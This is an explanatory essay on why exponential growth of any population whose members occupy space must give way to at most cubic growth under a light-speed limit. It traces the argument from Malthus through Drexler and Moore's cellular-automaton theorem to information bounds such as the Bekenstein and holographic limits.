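# Why exponential growth and colonisation must end when every entity needs some space

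## The argument in brief and where it came from

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same fraction in each unit of time. Bacteria in a fresh dish grow this way for a while, and savings do so at compound interest. A population whose members take up space cannot grow this way for ever. People, space probes or computers need more space as their numbers rise, and the region they can reach expands no faster than light travels. An exponentially growing population would eventually need more space than it could have reached, so its growth must slow before then. Writers on population, spaceflight and nanotechnology have made versions of this argument since the 1970s. It derives from Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population.

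The argument fits in three lines:

1. Each entity needs at least some volume v in order to exist. This least requirement is its footprint.
2. Nothing outruns light, so a population that starts in one small place can have spread, after a time t, through a ball of radius ct at most, where c is the speed of light. This ball is the reachable region, and its volume, (4/3)πc³t³, grows as the cube of time.
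3. At most (4/3)πc³t³/v entities can therefore exist at time t. Every exponential eventually overtakes every multiple of t³, so the number of entities cannot stay exponential.

If the population already fills a ball of radius R at the start, the radius becomes R + ct, and the added R makes no difference in the long run.

### Kinds of growth

An exponentially growing population has size N(t) = N₀·e^(rt) at time t, where N₀ is the starting number and r is the growth rate. Its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r, however large the population becomes. At 2% a year, the doubling time is about 35 years. Exponential growth can also be slow. At a hundredth of a percent a year, a population takes almost 7,000 years to double, and the argument still applies, though the population takes longer to reach the limit.

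Polynomial growth is no faster than a fixed power of time, such as t (linear), t² (quadratic) or t³ (cubic). In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that build copies of themselves, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle write that replicators (anything that makes copies of itself, living or artificial) may slow from exponential to polynomial growth, or stop growing, when they meet a constraint.

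The table below compares a population that doubles every period with a ball-shaped region whose radius starts at one unit and grows by one unit per period. The region starts with room for exactly one entity, so the last column also shows the largest population it can hold. The linear column shows growth by a fixed amount each period, as Malthus assumed for food.

| Periods elapsed | Doubling population | Linear growth | Room, growing as a cube |
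|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 216 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1,331 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 12 | 1,728 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 13 | 2,197 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 9,261 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 41 | 68,921 |

The cube has more room than the population needs for the first ten periods. In the eleventh the population overtakes it, and by the fortieth it would need about sixteen million times the room available. The population doubles every period, while the cube grows by a shrinking factor, from 8 in the first period to 1.3 in the eleventh and 1.08 in the fortieth. Starting with more room only delays the crossing. If the region had started with space for a billion entities instead of one, the population would have overtaken it in the forty-seventh period. The crossing time is the moment when a population assumed to grow exponentially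 would need more room than the reachable region holds. A real population's growth has to slow before then.

The standard model of such a slowdown is logistic growth, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst proposed in the nineteenth century. Its equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the carrying capacity, the largest population a place can support. While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows almost exponentially. As N approaches K, the bracket and the growth rate both fall towards zero.

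Carrying capacity is hard to estimate for human beings. Joel Cohen (1992), in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, pointed out that it depends on technology, institutions, trade and what people want from life. Published estimates of how many people the world's farms could feed ranged from 902 million (in 1945) to 147 billion (in 1967). Carrying capacity also depends on how far ahead one looks. In Cohen's example, a field has 60 inches of topsoil, the crop needs 18 inches, and the farmer loses one inch a year. The harvests show no sign of trouble for 42 years, but in the forty-third year the roots reach rock.

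When a population spreads through space, its carrying capacity K rises because it can reach more places every year, but K grows no faster than t³.

### Three claims it is easy to mistake for this one

Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, concludes from the physical limits on technology that growth of the kind seen today must end "relatively soon". That conclusion depends on estimates of where the limits lie and how close the economy already is to them. The spatial argument does not rely on these estimates, so it cannot show when growth will end. With a small enough footprint per entity and a low enough growth rate, exponential growth could continue for a very long time before reaching the cubic limit.

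It also differs from a forecast, which assumes that some trend will continue. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it ran to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Human numbers had been growing faster than exponentially. Discover's *Ten Myths of Population* gives successive doubling times of about 1,650 years, under 200 years, 100 years and 45 years. The curve failed because the world growth rate fell after peaking at around 2% a year in 1965. World population passed 8 billion in November 2022, according to Federico and Tena (2023), who note that demographers have long read the modern surge as a temporary phase between a regime of high mortality and high fertility and one in which both are low. Such a change of trend does not affect a bound, which only rules out trends that no population could follow indefinitely.

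The spatial argument is also separate from the claim that growth on Earth is unsustainable. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, lists five quantities that were all increasing exponentially: population, food production, industrialisation, pollution and the consumption of nonrenewable resources. The worry there is that a single planet has a fixed stock of resources. Jones, in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, sorts current opinion into "limiters", who see unavoidable limits approaching fast, and "growthers", who expect innovation and expansion to go on. Both camps can accept the spatial argument. It doesn't help limiters with any problem of this century, and growthers who look to space to escape Earth's limits will meet a different, much more distant limit there.

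The argument also does not depend on the universe being finite. In an infinite universe, the reachable region is still a finite ball at every moment, and exponential growth still eventually exceeds cubic growth. If space is also static, a population can keep growing and settling new places forever, because t³ has no upper limit, but not at the constant percentage rate that exponential growth requires. A quantity that grows as t³ has a relative growth rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million.

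### From Malthus's line to Drexler's cube

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) to argue against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed that human society could improve without limit. He assumed that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will persist. He argued that population, when unchecked, grows in a geometrical ratio (1, 2, 4, 8) while food grows only in an arithmetical one (1, 2, 3, 4). He took the doubling time to be 25 years, as in the young United States. Britain then had about seven million people, so on his assumptions it would have 112 million after a century but food for only 35 million, leaving 77 million "totally unprovided for".

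Malthus then repeated the sum for the whole Earth, to rule out emigration as a solution. The ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10 after two and a quarter centuries and 4,096 to 13 after three centuries (the rows for nine and twelve periods in the table). He said he had put "no limits whatever" on what the Earth could produce. Food might increase for ever and still fall behind, because population was a power "of a superior order". The later argument about space has the same structure, in that a resource grows without end but the population grows faster. Malthus also wrote that, with ample food and room, the germs of life on Earth "would fill millions of worlds" in a few thousand years.

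Malthus did not claim much originality, and named David Hume, Adam Smith and Robert Wallace as forerunners. The encyclopedia entry *Limits of Growth* nonetheless credits him with the first formal, quasi-mathematical statement that growth cannot continue indefinitely. According to the entry, his idea of a clash between quantities that grow at different rates never became established in economics, where concepts of stability and equilibrium came to dominate.

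The weak point in Malthus's argument was his assumption that food production could grow only linearly, which no law of nature supported. He thought Britain's harvest could at best double in 25 years, and that it was impossible to suppose it could quadruple in 50. But Cohen observed that by 1992 the world's population had risen from under one billion to 5.5 billion, and that food production in many regions had grown even faster, through new land, machinery, fertiliser and better crops. The argument therefore needed to replace the straight line with a curve that better farming could not change.

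The speed of light limits how fast a population can spread. The mathematician Edward Moore proved a related bound in 1962 for patterns that copy themselves on a grid, where influence also spreads at a limited speed. Demographers first used the idea to show that growth at a steady rate leads to absurdity. In 1970 Ansley Coale of Princeton noted that the population of the United States had grown by half since 1940, and calculated what would happen if it kept growing by half every thirty years. The country would have a billion people shortly before 2100 and one for every square foot of its land six or seven centuries later. After about 1,500 years, they would outweigh the Earth. In Cohen's account of the calculation, a few thousand years of such growth would produce "a sphere of flesh" whose radius, neglecting relativity, increased at the speed of light. Coale concluded that the long-run growth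 rate must be very close to zero. Cubic growth meets that condition because its percentage rate falls towards zero.

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner asked whether emigration to other stars could relieve a crowded planet. He answered that even perfect technology would only postpone the problem by some centuries. He credited the point about light speed to a "private remark" by his fellow astronomer Frank Drake. The paper, an earlier version of which appeared in 1972, also repeats the failed forecast of an infinite population in 2026.

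The engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), made the repair to Malthus explicit. The book is about nanotechnology, and its tenth chapter, "The Limits to Growth", follows the supply of resources outwards. Humanity uses less than a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. The Sun gives off a billion times the power that reaches the Earth, the galaxy holds a hundred billion suns, and the visible universe holds a hundred billion galaxies. One might expect a writer with that inventory to dismiss Malthus. Drexler instead judged him "essentially right", and wrong chiefly about timing and details:

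> Even if the universe were infinitely large, we still could not travel infinitely fast.

He reasoned that as the frontier moves outwards, it opens up new resources at an increasing rate, so the supply grows cubically rather than linearly. He argued that exponential growth outruns cubic growth too, "as easily as it would linear". That is a little too strong, because exponential growth is just as sure to overtake cubic growth but takes longer to do it. In the table, the doubling population passes the linear supply in the second period and the cubic supply only in the eleventh, which is after more than 250 years with Malthus's 25-year doubling.

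Drexler estimated that unchecked population growth would overrun the available resources in "one or two thousand years at most". The time needed to reach those resources matters more here than their total amount. Growth of 2% a year for 2,000 years multiplies a population about 2 × 10¹⁷ times. By Drexler's inventory, the galaxy's suns together put out some 10²⁰ times the power that falls on the Earth, which would be ample. But the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, and in 2,000 years nobody could have reached more than a small part of it. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, later reprinted the passage on a web page called *The Cassandra Prophecy*, commenting that space colonisation postpones the population problem without solving it. Drexler was cheerful about the prospect. He called endless exponential growth "a fantasy" but wrote that the spread of life faced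 "no fixed bound".

Ten years later, the argument was no longer just about people and food. In November 1996 a contributor to an internet mailing list wrote that nobody could beat Malthus, or exponential growth "in a limited universe", in the really long run. Another asked since when Malthus had been a prophet of the future. Anders Sandberg (1996), then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, replied in a message headed "Re: accept no limits" that Malthus's argument was valid, for reasons that did not require a limited universe. Nothing can expand faster than light, and the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of given size and energy can hold, seems to apply inside a bounded volume. Exponential growth of "*anything*" is therefore possible only in the short term, after which growth can be no faster than the cube of time (t³). He added that the short term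 "could be *very* long", and that he was assuming Minkowski spacetime, the flat, unexpanding spacetime of special relativity.

Sandberg's version covers minds and computers as well as bodies because he based it on information. He also named three ways to escape the limit. Faster-than-light travel or an empire linked by wormholes (hypothetical shortcuts through spacetime) would enlarge the reachable region, and breaking the Bekenstein bound would let an entity's footprint shrink without limit. He wrote that nobody knew any of these to be possible, though wormholes might be "less unlikely than the others".

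## The proof, in open space and on a grid

The proof needs four assumptions. First, space is flat and static, so school geometry applies. Second, the whole population fits inside a ball of radius R₀ at time zero, and every later entity comes from an earlier one, by birth, copying or manufacture. Third, nothing moves faster than light. Fourth, each entity fills a volume of at least v, its footprint, and shares that volume with no other entity. Time t is the reading on a clock that stays at the starting place.

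Take any entity that exists at time t and trace its ancestry. It began where its parent was, the parent began where the grandparent was, and so on back to a founder inside the starting ball. Joined together, these journeys make one path. No part of the journey was faster than light, so the path is at most ct long, and the entity lies within a distance R₀ + ct of the centre. The same goes for every other entity. Their footprints do not overlap, so together they cannot exceed the volume of a ball of that radius:

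N(t) ≤ (4π/3)(R₀ + ct)³ / v

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the same cubic formula for a fleet of interstellar probes, with the probes' top speed in place of c and the number of useful sites per unit volume in place of 1/v.

It remains to show that N₀·e^(rt) breaks this limit for every growth rate r above zero, however small. The exponential function is the sum of an endless series:

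e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + …

When x is positive, every term is positive, so the sum is larger than any one of its terms. Setting x = rt shows that e^(rt) is larger than r⁴t⁴/24. An exponential population is therefore larger than a fixed multiple of t⁴, while the ceiling is a multiple of t³ once the starting radius has become negligible. The ratio of the population to the ceiling then grows at least in proportion to t, so it eventually passes any number.

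The series also gives an upper bound on how long the growth can last. Once ct exceeds R₀, the ball's radius is less than 2ct, and some algebra shows that the population must exceed the limit by t = 256πc³/(N₀vr⁴). This time is finite for every r above zero, which completes the proof. The bound is far too high to be a useful estimate. For 8 billion people growing at 1% a year, it is about 10⁵⁰ years, whereas solving the equation directly gives about 12,000. The same method works if the available space grows as any power of time, because the series always contains a term with a higher power.

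A population that filled the ball at every moment would grow in proportion to (R₀ + ct)³. Its growth rate, meaning the yearly increase divided by the population, would be 3c/(R₀ + ct), which approaches 3/t as ct becomes much larger than R₀. Because t³ doubles when t rises by 26%, the population would then need 260 years to double after the first thousand years, and 260,000 years after the first million.

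The computer scientist Michael Arbib imagined growth of this kind in 1974. According to *More Recent Developments*, a survey of work on self-replicating machines since the 1960s, he suggested that a civilisation could contact others by sending out machines that copy themselves each time they travel a fixed distance. The machines would form an expanding sphere of constant density. The number of machines at its surface has to rise by 21% as the surface moves from ten units out to eleven, but by only 2% as it moves from 100 to 101.

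The bound is only an upper limit. A population may stay far below it, level off or die out. It may also grow much faster than 3/t for a while if it starts with plenty of spare room or is recovering from a collapse.

### A ball packed with people

Suppose that 8 billion people, each with a volume of 0.07 cubic metres, were packed together without gaps. They would fill a ball about a kilometre across. Now let the population grow exponentially while the surface of the ball moves outwards at the speed of light. The crossing time is the solution of

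N₀·v·e^(rt) = (4π/3)(ct)³

The starting radius can be left out because light covers those first 500 metres in under two millionths of a second. With t in years, taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = (91.6 + 3 ln t) / r

A ball one light year in radius would hold the original crowd about 6 × 10³⁹ times over, and 91.6 is the natural logarithm of that number. The crossing time is about 12,000 years at 1% growth a year, about 5,900 years at 2%, and 154 years at one doubling a year.

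The growth rate r divides the whole right-hand side, so halving it roughly doubles the wait. The footprint v and the starting number N₀ appear only inside the logarithm. Making v a thousand times smaller adds just 6.9 to the 91.6, which delays the crossing by about 700 years at 1% growth. The table shows the effect of much larger changes.

| Case | Growth rate | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people, light speed | 1% a year | 12,000 years |
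| One founder instead of 8 billion | 1% a year | 14,300 years |
| Footprint a billion times smaller, about a grain of sand | 1% a year | 14,100 years |
| Top speed of 1% of the speed of light | 1% a year | 10,600 years |
| 8 billion people, light speed | 0.5% a year | 24,400 years |
| 8 billion people, light speed | 0.01% a year | 1.3 million years |

If the population spreads a hundred times more slowly, the region it can reach is a million times smaller, but it runs out of space only about 1,400 years sooner, because a population growing at 1% a year grows a millionfold in that time.

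Every simplification in the example favours continued growth. It leaves no space for air, food or movement, and ignores the fact that a ball of human bodies would collapse into a black hole before it was as wide as Jupiter's orbit. Settlers can also travel ahead at light speed, leaving room behind them for their descendants. A packed crowd that moved outwards only as it ran out of room would fail sooner, at the "light cage" radius of 3c/r (300 light years at 1% a year), where its edge would have to move at light speed. Accounting for these limits would bring the crossing forward, so exponential growth at 1% a year would have to end well before the 12,000 years were up.

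### Moore's theorem

In a 1956 article quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Edward Moore proposed a self-reproducing machine "of considerable economic value" that would not need a stockroom of ready-made parts. If each machine reproduced once a year, a single machine would have more than a billion descendants within 30 years, and they would soon fill the oceans and continents. If the machines were the size of a person and kept doubling every year, after 188 years their total volume would exceed that of a ball that had been expanding at light speed since the start.

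Moore's growth theorem, published in "Machine Models of Self-Reproduction" (1962), concerns cellular automata, the simplified worlds in which John von Neumann had studied self-reproduction. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could produce something as complex as itself (Sayama and Nehaniv, *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, 2024).

*Introduction to and Survey of Cellular Automata or Polyautomata Theory* (Smith, 1976) describes a cellular automaton as an infinite chessboard with a small, identical computer on each square. Each square, or cell, is in one of a fixed number of states. All the cells update together at each tick of a clock, and a table determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. Von Neumann's cells had 29 states and four neighbours, so his table needed about 20 million entries.

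One of the states is the quiescent state, which represents empty space. A quiescent cell can become active only if at least one of its neighbours is active. A machine is a pattern of active cells, and it reproduces by activating cells elsewhere until they form a copy of it.

In Sayama and Nehaniv's statement of Moore's criterion, a pattern in otherwise quiescent space replicates itself if, for every number N, there is a time by which at least N copies exist. The number of copies therefore has no upper limit, but Moore's theorem limits how fast it can grow. On a flat grid where each cell affects only its neighbours, there are at most kT² copies at time T, where k is a constant that depends on the pattern.

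The proof works the same way as the one for open space. Suppose the starting pattern fits into a square with sides of s cells and contains m active cells.

1. A cell that does not touch the square has only quiescent neighbours, so it is still quiescent after the first tick. Activity can therefore advance by at most one cell on each side.
2. The same is true at every later tick. After T ticks, all the activity lies inside a square with sides of s + 2T cells.
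3. Each copy needs m active cells of its own, so there are at most (s + 2T)²/m copies.
4. From the first tick onwards, s + 2T is no larger than (s + 2)T. The number of copies is therefore at most kT², with k = (s + 2)²/m.

The proof works in any number of dimensions. On a grid with d dimensions, the square becomes a box with (s + 2T)^d cells, and the number of copies is at most a constant times T^d. Growth is therefore at most linear on a row of cells and at most cubic on a three-dimensional grid. If cells can affect others up to q steps away, the box widens by 2q cells per tick instead of two, which changes the constant but not the power of T.

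The number of active cells, m, corresponds to the footprint, and one cell per tick to the speed of light. Enthusiasts of John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, also call one cell per tick the speed of light.

A simple replicator from Scientific American illustrates the theorem. Each cell in a grid either holds a plus sign or is vacant. A cell holds a plus at the next tick if exactly one of its four neighbours holds one now, and otherwise it is vacant. A single plus becomes four. If each of those also became four, the population would quadruple at every tick, but the copies interfere with each other because a cell between two pluses stays vacant.

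| Ticks (T) | Quadrupling every tick | Actual number | Ceiling, (2T + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 49 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 81 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 64 | 225 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 4 | 289 |
| 15 | about 1.1 billion | 256 | 961 |
| 31 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1,024 | 3,969 |

At ticks 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, the population is exactly (T + 1)², so its peaks grow as the square of time. One tick after each peak, it falls back to four pluses, further apart than before. Sayama and Nehaniv call replicators of this kind trivial, because the copying comes from the grid's "physics" and not from anything the pattern does. Moore's ceiling applies to both trivial and elaborate replicators.

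*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a less trivial case, a loop of five cells, found in 1993, that copies itself in 17 ticks. If every loop kept copying itself at that pace, the population would double every 17 ticks and exceed Moore's ceiling at about tick 270, in the sixteenth generation.

Growth on a grid varies far more than readers might expect from the theorem. In *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, Eppstein (2009) studied rules like those of the Game of Life, in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Under any rule that brings a dead cell to life when it has exactly one live neighbour, a single live cell spreads as fast as possible. After k ticks, its descendants span a square of (2k + 1) × (2k + 1) cells, with a live cell at each corner.

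Other rules allow no spread. A dead cell outside a rectangle touches at most three cells inside it, so if births need four or more live neighbours, no pattern can leave the rectangle it started in. This applies to 16,384 of the 131,072 rules that Eppstein considered. The kT² ceiling holds for these rules as well as for the fastest ones.

A pattern's growth need not follow a single power of time. *Boundary growth in one-dimensional cellular automata* (2012) constructs an automaton on a row of cells in which the pattern's width alternates for ever between growing like the square root of time and growing in proportion to time. In another of the paper's automata, boundary growth suddenly speeds up sharply at tick 524,557, so the first half a million ticks would have been a poor guide to its later growth. The linear limit on growth along a row of cells still held throughout.

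### Which assumptions do the work

Moore's 1962 paper also contains a theorem about "Garden of Eden" configurations, patterns that can exist only at the start because no earlier pattern leads to them. The web page *Garden of Eden States* reproduces his assumptions, which are that the universe is homogeneous, space and time come in whole-number steps, "only local action can occur at any one time", space is Euclidean, the laws are deterministic, and erasing is possible. Moore allowed for "perhaps other hidden ones which I have not noticed".

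His growth theorem needs only three of the six. Discrete cells supply the minimum size, local action supplies the speed limit, and Euclidean space makes the box grow as a power of time. The proof would still hold if each cell's next state were chosen at random or if the rules differed from place to place.

The growth theorem also assumes that a dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead. Eppstein excludes rules that violate this, because under them every finite pattern becomes infinite at the first tick. In open space, the matching assumption is that every entity comes from an earlier one. If entities also arose independently in distant places, the bound would still apply to the descendants of any one group of founders, but not to the total.

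The proof depends on entities having a minimum size, though how small they can be is a question for physics. If entities halved in volume each generation, a population could double every generation and never need more room than its founders did. But the shrinking would have to continue for ever. At 1% growth a year in a fixed volume, entities that began with a person's volume would be smaller than a proton after about 10,000 years.

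Special relativity complicates the assumption that each entity takes up a fixed volume. To an observer at the starting place, a fast-moving body is shorter in its direction of motion by a factor γ. Fast-moving entities therefore take up less room than the same entities at rest, and at high enough speeds the cubic bound could fail. But a fast-moving entity's clock also runs slow by the same factor. If an entity has volume v at rest and can have at most b offspring in a year of its own time, then at high speed it takes up a volume of v/γ and has at most b/γ offspring per year on the observer's clock. Births per year per unit of occupied volume therefore never exceed b/v, whatever the speed. Total births per year are at most b/v times the volume of the ball, which grows as t³. The population can therefore grow no faster than t⁴, which is still slower than exponential growth.

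Without any speed limit, the population could spread as fast as its growth required. At constant density, its radius and the speed of its edge would both have to grow at a third of the population's growth rate, so at 1% growth that speed would double about every 208 years. A higher but fixed speed limit would only delay the end of exponential growth. A limit of a thousand times the speed of light would make the reachable volume a billion times larger, and at 1% growth the crossing time would rise from 12,000 to 14,100 years. Shrinking the footprint by a factor of a billion would have the same effect on the crossing time.

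Overlap matters only if it is unlimited. If up to a billion entities could share the same space, the ceiling would be a billion times higher and the crossing time would again be 14,100 years. Some things can overlap in unlimited numbers. Beams of light pass through each other, and any number of photons can occupy the same state. Counting volumes puts no limit on such entities, so a bound on them would have to come from the energy or information that a region can hold.

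On a grid, growth is still quadratic even if copies can overlap without limit, because each cell has only a fixed number of states. Two different copies in the same orientation cannot have their top left corners in the same cell, and the pattern can be turned or reflected in eight ways, so the number of copies is at most eight times the number of cells within reach.

The remaining assumption is flat space, and without it the theorem can fail even when entities have a fixed size, never overlap and never outrun light. In hyperbolic space, lines that start out parallel spread apart, and there is more room at a distance than in flat space. A ball of radius R has the volume

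πL³(sinh(2R/L) − 2R/L)

Here L is a length that measures the curvature, and sinh x means (e^x − e^(−x))/2. When R is much smaller than L, the volume is close to the ordinary (4/3)πR³. When R is much larger than L, it is close to (π/2)L³e^(2R/L), which grows exponentially with R. With R = ct, the relative growth rate of the room within reach approaches 2c/L. A population could keep growing exponentially for ever at a rate below 2c/L, but would still run out of room at a higher rate.

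LifeWiki's *Cellular automaton* notes that mathematicians have also defined cellular automata on tilings of hyperbolic space. The simplest grid on which the number of cells within reach grows exponentially is a branching tree, where every cell touches three others and no path loops back to its start. There are 3·2^T − 2 cells within T steps of any cell. After 20 steps that makes 3,145,726 cells, compared with 841 on a square grid where each cell has four neighbours. On the tree, a one-cell pattern that copies itself into every vacant neighbour roughly doubles its numbers at each tick and can keep doing so for ever. Moore's proof fails there because the cells within reach no longer fit inside a box whose volume is a power of T.

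Curvature makes little difference in the real universe, which is flat as far as astronomers can measure. If it is hyperbolic, L is at least about 100 billion light years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, curvature that slight could sustain exponential growth of at most two billionths of a percent a year, or one doubling every 35 billion years.

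## How little space an entity could need

The proof does not specify how small an entity could be. A mind running on a computer, for example, might need far less room than a human body. Because the crossing time depends only on the logarithm of the footprint, making the footprint ten times smaller delays the crossing by about ln 10 / r, which is 230 years at 1% annual growth and 115 years at 2%. The exact delay is a few years longer because the reachable region grows in the meantime.

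In the table, the population starts at 8 billion and grows at 1% a year, and each row gives every entity a smaller footprint than the row before. Two of the rows are based on an assumed 10¹⁵ bits of memory per mind, or about 125 terabytes. Nobody knows the true number, but if it were a thousand times larger, the crossing in the third row would come only about 700 years sooner.

| One entity | Volume in cubic metres | Crossing time |
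|---|---|---|
| Human body | 0.07 | 12,000 years |
| One-litre computer | 10⁻³ | 12,400 years |
| Mind of 10¹⁵ bits, one atom per bit | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 15,100 years |
| Ten carbon atoms | 6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 18,300 years |
| Smallest region that could hold 10¹⁵ bits | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 30,900 years |

The third row is less fanciful than it looks. Magnetic storage uses about a million atoms per bit, and DNA can store a bit in 32 (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021, *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*). In principle one atom is enough, for example in a diamond that encodes each bit as a lighter or heavier carbon atom. A mind stored this way would be a crystal a fiftieth of a millimetre across, and 8 billion of them would weigh about 170 grams. Replacing people with these crystals would delay the crossing by about 3,100 years. The fourth row is beyond anything known, since no machine of ten atoms can copy itself.

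Sandberg and Manheim also estimate how much information the Milky Way could store. If all its ordinary matter became carbon storing one bit per atom, it would hold about 10⁶⁷ bits. If its entire mass became light circulating in long loops, it would hold about 10¹⁰⁵ bits. At 1% growth a year, a population would use up that 10³⁸-fold increase in about 8,800 years.

### Why there is a floor

Entities made of light would still be limited by information, even though they escape a limit on volume. An entity with memories of its own must store them in some physical state, and a region of limited size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states.

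The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found the first general limit of this kind in 1981 by considering what happens when a box falls into a black hole. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Entropy measures how much information it would take to specify a system's exact state. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls. A box that drops into a black hole takes its entropy out of the visible world, so Bekenstein had proposed that the hole has an entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its horizon.
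2. The horizon must then grow enough to make up for the entropy in the box. Its growth depends on how much energy the box adds. To keep that small, one could lower the box slowly on a string and extract useful work from its descent before letting go.
3. The box has a size, however, and its centre cannot come closer to the horizon than its radius R without part of it falling in. It therefore always adds some energy. If the box has energy E, this is enough to raise the hole's entropy by 2πRE/ħc, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant.
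4. The entropy of the box cannot exceed that amount, or the second law would fail.

Measured in bits, the Bekenstein bound is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

The gravitational constant cancels out, so the bound also applies to boxes that never go near a black hole. It allows about 10⁴² bits for one kilogram of matter in a one-litre ball.

This bound by itself does not set a smallest size, because a smaller region can hold the same information if it contains more energy. But energy has mass, and a mass M squeezed into a radius below 2GM/c² becomes a black hole (G is the gravitational constant). A ball of radius R can therefore contain at most the energy Rc⁴/2G. Putting that into the Bekenstein bound gives the holographic bound:

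I ≤ A / (4 L² ln 2)

Here A is the ball's surface area and L is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. In 1999 Bousso proposed a version that also covers expanding and collapsing space. Sandberg and Manheim put the resulting limit at about 10⁶⁶ bits in a cubic centimetre.

The last row of the table comes from this formula. The smallest ball that could hold 10¹⁵ bits has a radius of 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ metres. It would be a black hole weighing about 160 grams, almost eight billion times as much as the diamond version.

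Under the holographic bound, the number of minds with 10¹⁵ bits each can grow no faster than t² in the long run, rather than t³, because the bound depends on the surface area of the reachable region instead of its volume. Growing at 1% a year, 8 billion such minds would reach this limit after about 19,800 years, instead of the 30,900 years that their volume alone would allow.

### Computing at the limit

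In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates the limits of a computer made from one kilogram of matter in one litre of space. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, so the computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If it uses all the energy in its mass, that is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Entropy limits its memory to about 2 × 10³¹ bits, enough for some 2 × 10¹⁶ minds of the assumed size.

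To reach these figures, the computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the computer made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could still hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

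Compressing the computer further does not help. If the same kilogram were compressed into a black hole, it would perform no more operations per second, its memory would fall to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

Lloyd wrote that if computers kept doubling in power every two years, which he thought highly unlikely, they would reach the limits of his one-kilogram machine in about 250 years. A civilisation could then build more machines. In 2004 Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimated how long doubling could continue if it used everything within reach. Their answer was no more than about 600 years, on these assumptions:

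- The expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as it would under a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space.
- Self-replicating machines spread out at almost the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home. Machines that go further than half the distance to the cosmic event horizon can never get a signal back, and the expansion weakens the radiation on its way. The energy collected is about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, a sixty-fourth of what the matter inside the horizon contains.
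- The computer runs at the lowest temperature that an accelerating universe allows without refrigeration, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero.
- Processing a bit at temperature T costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

Dividing the available energy by the energy needed per bit gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. Reaching that number from a single bit takes about 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months per doubling. Computers that worked where they found the matter and sent home only their results would process about a sixth as much.

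Less than 600 years should remain, since computing began long ago. Vinding reports that Krauss later gave a figure of under 400 years, partly for this reason. The estimate is also generous because it includes energy from billions of light years away, though nothing sent out today could travel more than 600 light years in 600 years. At the pace of Moore's law, a tenfold increase in resources allows only five more years of growth.

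The energy needed per bit is the assumption most open to challenge. As Lloyd explains, only operations that destroy information, such as erasing a bit, have to give off heat. A computer could in principle do everything else reversibly and recover the energy it used. But errors still occur, and correcting them requires erasing information. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) calculates that the supply of fresh memory needed for error correction grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however low the error rate. Reversible computing could therefore let the same energy support far more computation, but not an unlimited amount.

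### Disputes over the bounds

Physicists argued about the Bekenstein bound for decades. Don Page pointed to quantum fields in a cavity, which can have less energy than empty space. With E below zero, the formula would set a negative limit on information. Bekenstein replied in *On Page's examples challenging the entropy bound* that Page had left out part of the energy, such as the energy of the cavity's walls. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) accepts that counting the complete system removes such counterexamples, but finds it unclear how to define the radius of a complete system. Bousso adds that including the walls could make the bound too loose to be interesting.

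Another objection was that if there were a huge number of kinds of photon, a single photon of unknown kind could carry more information than the bound permits. In 2003 Marolf, Minic and Ross calculated that for an accelerating observer, who can see only part of space, the photon's entropy stops rising at the bound however many kinds there are. In 2008 Horacio Casini defined the bound precisely, by comparing the entropy of a region with that of the same region when empty, and proved it.

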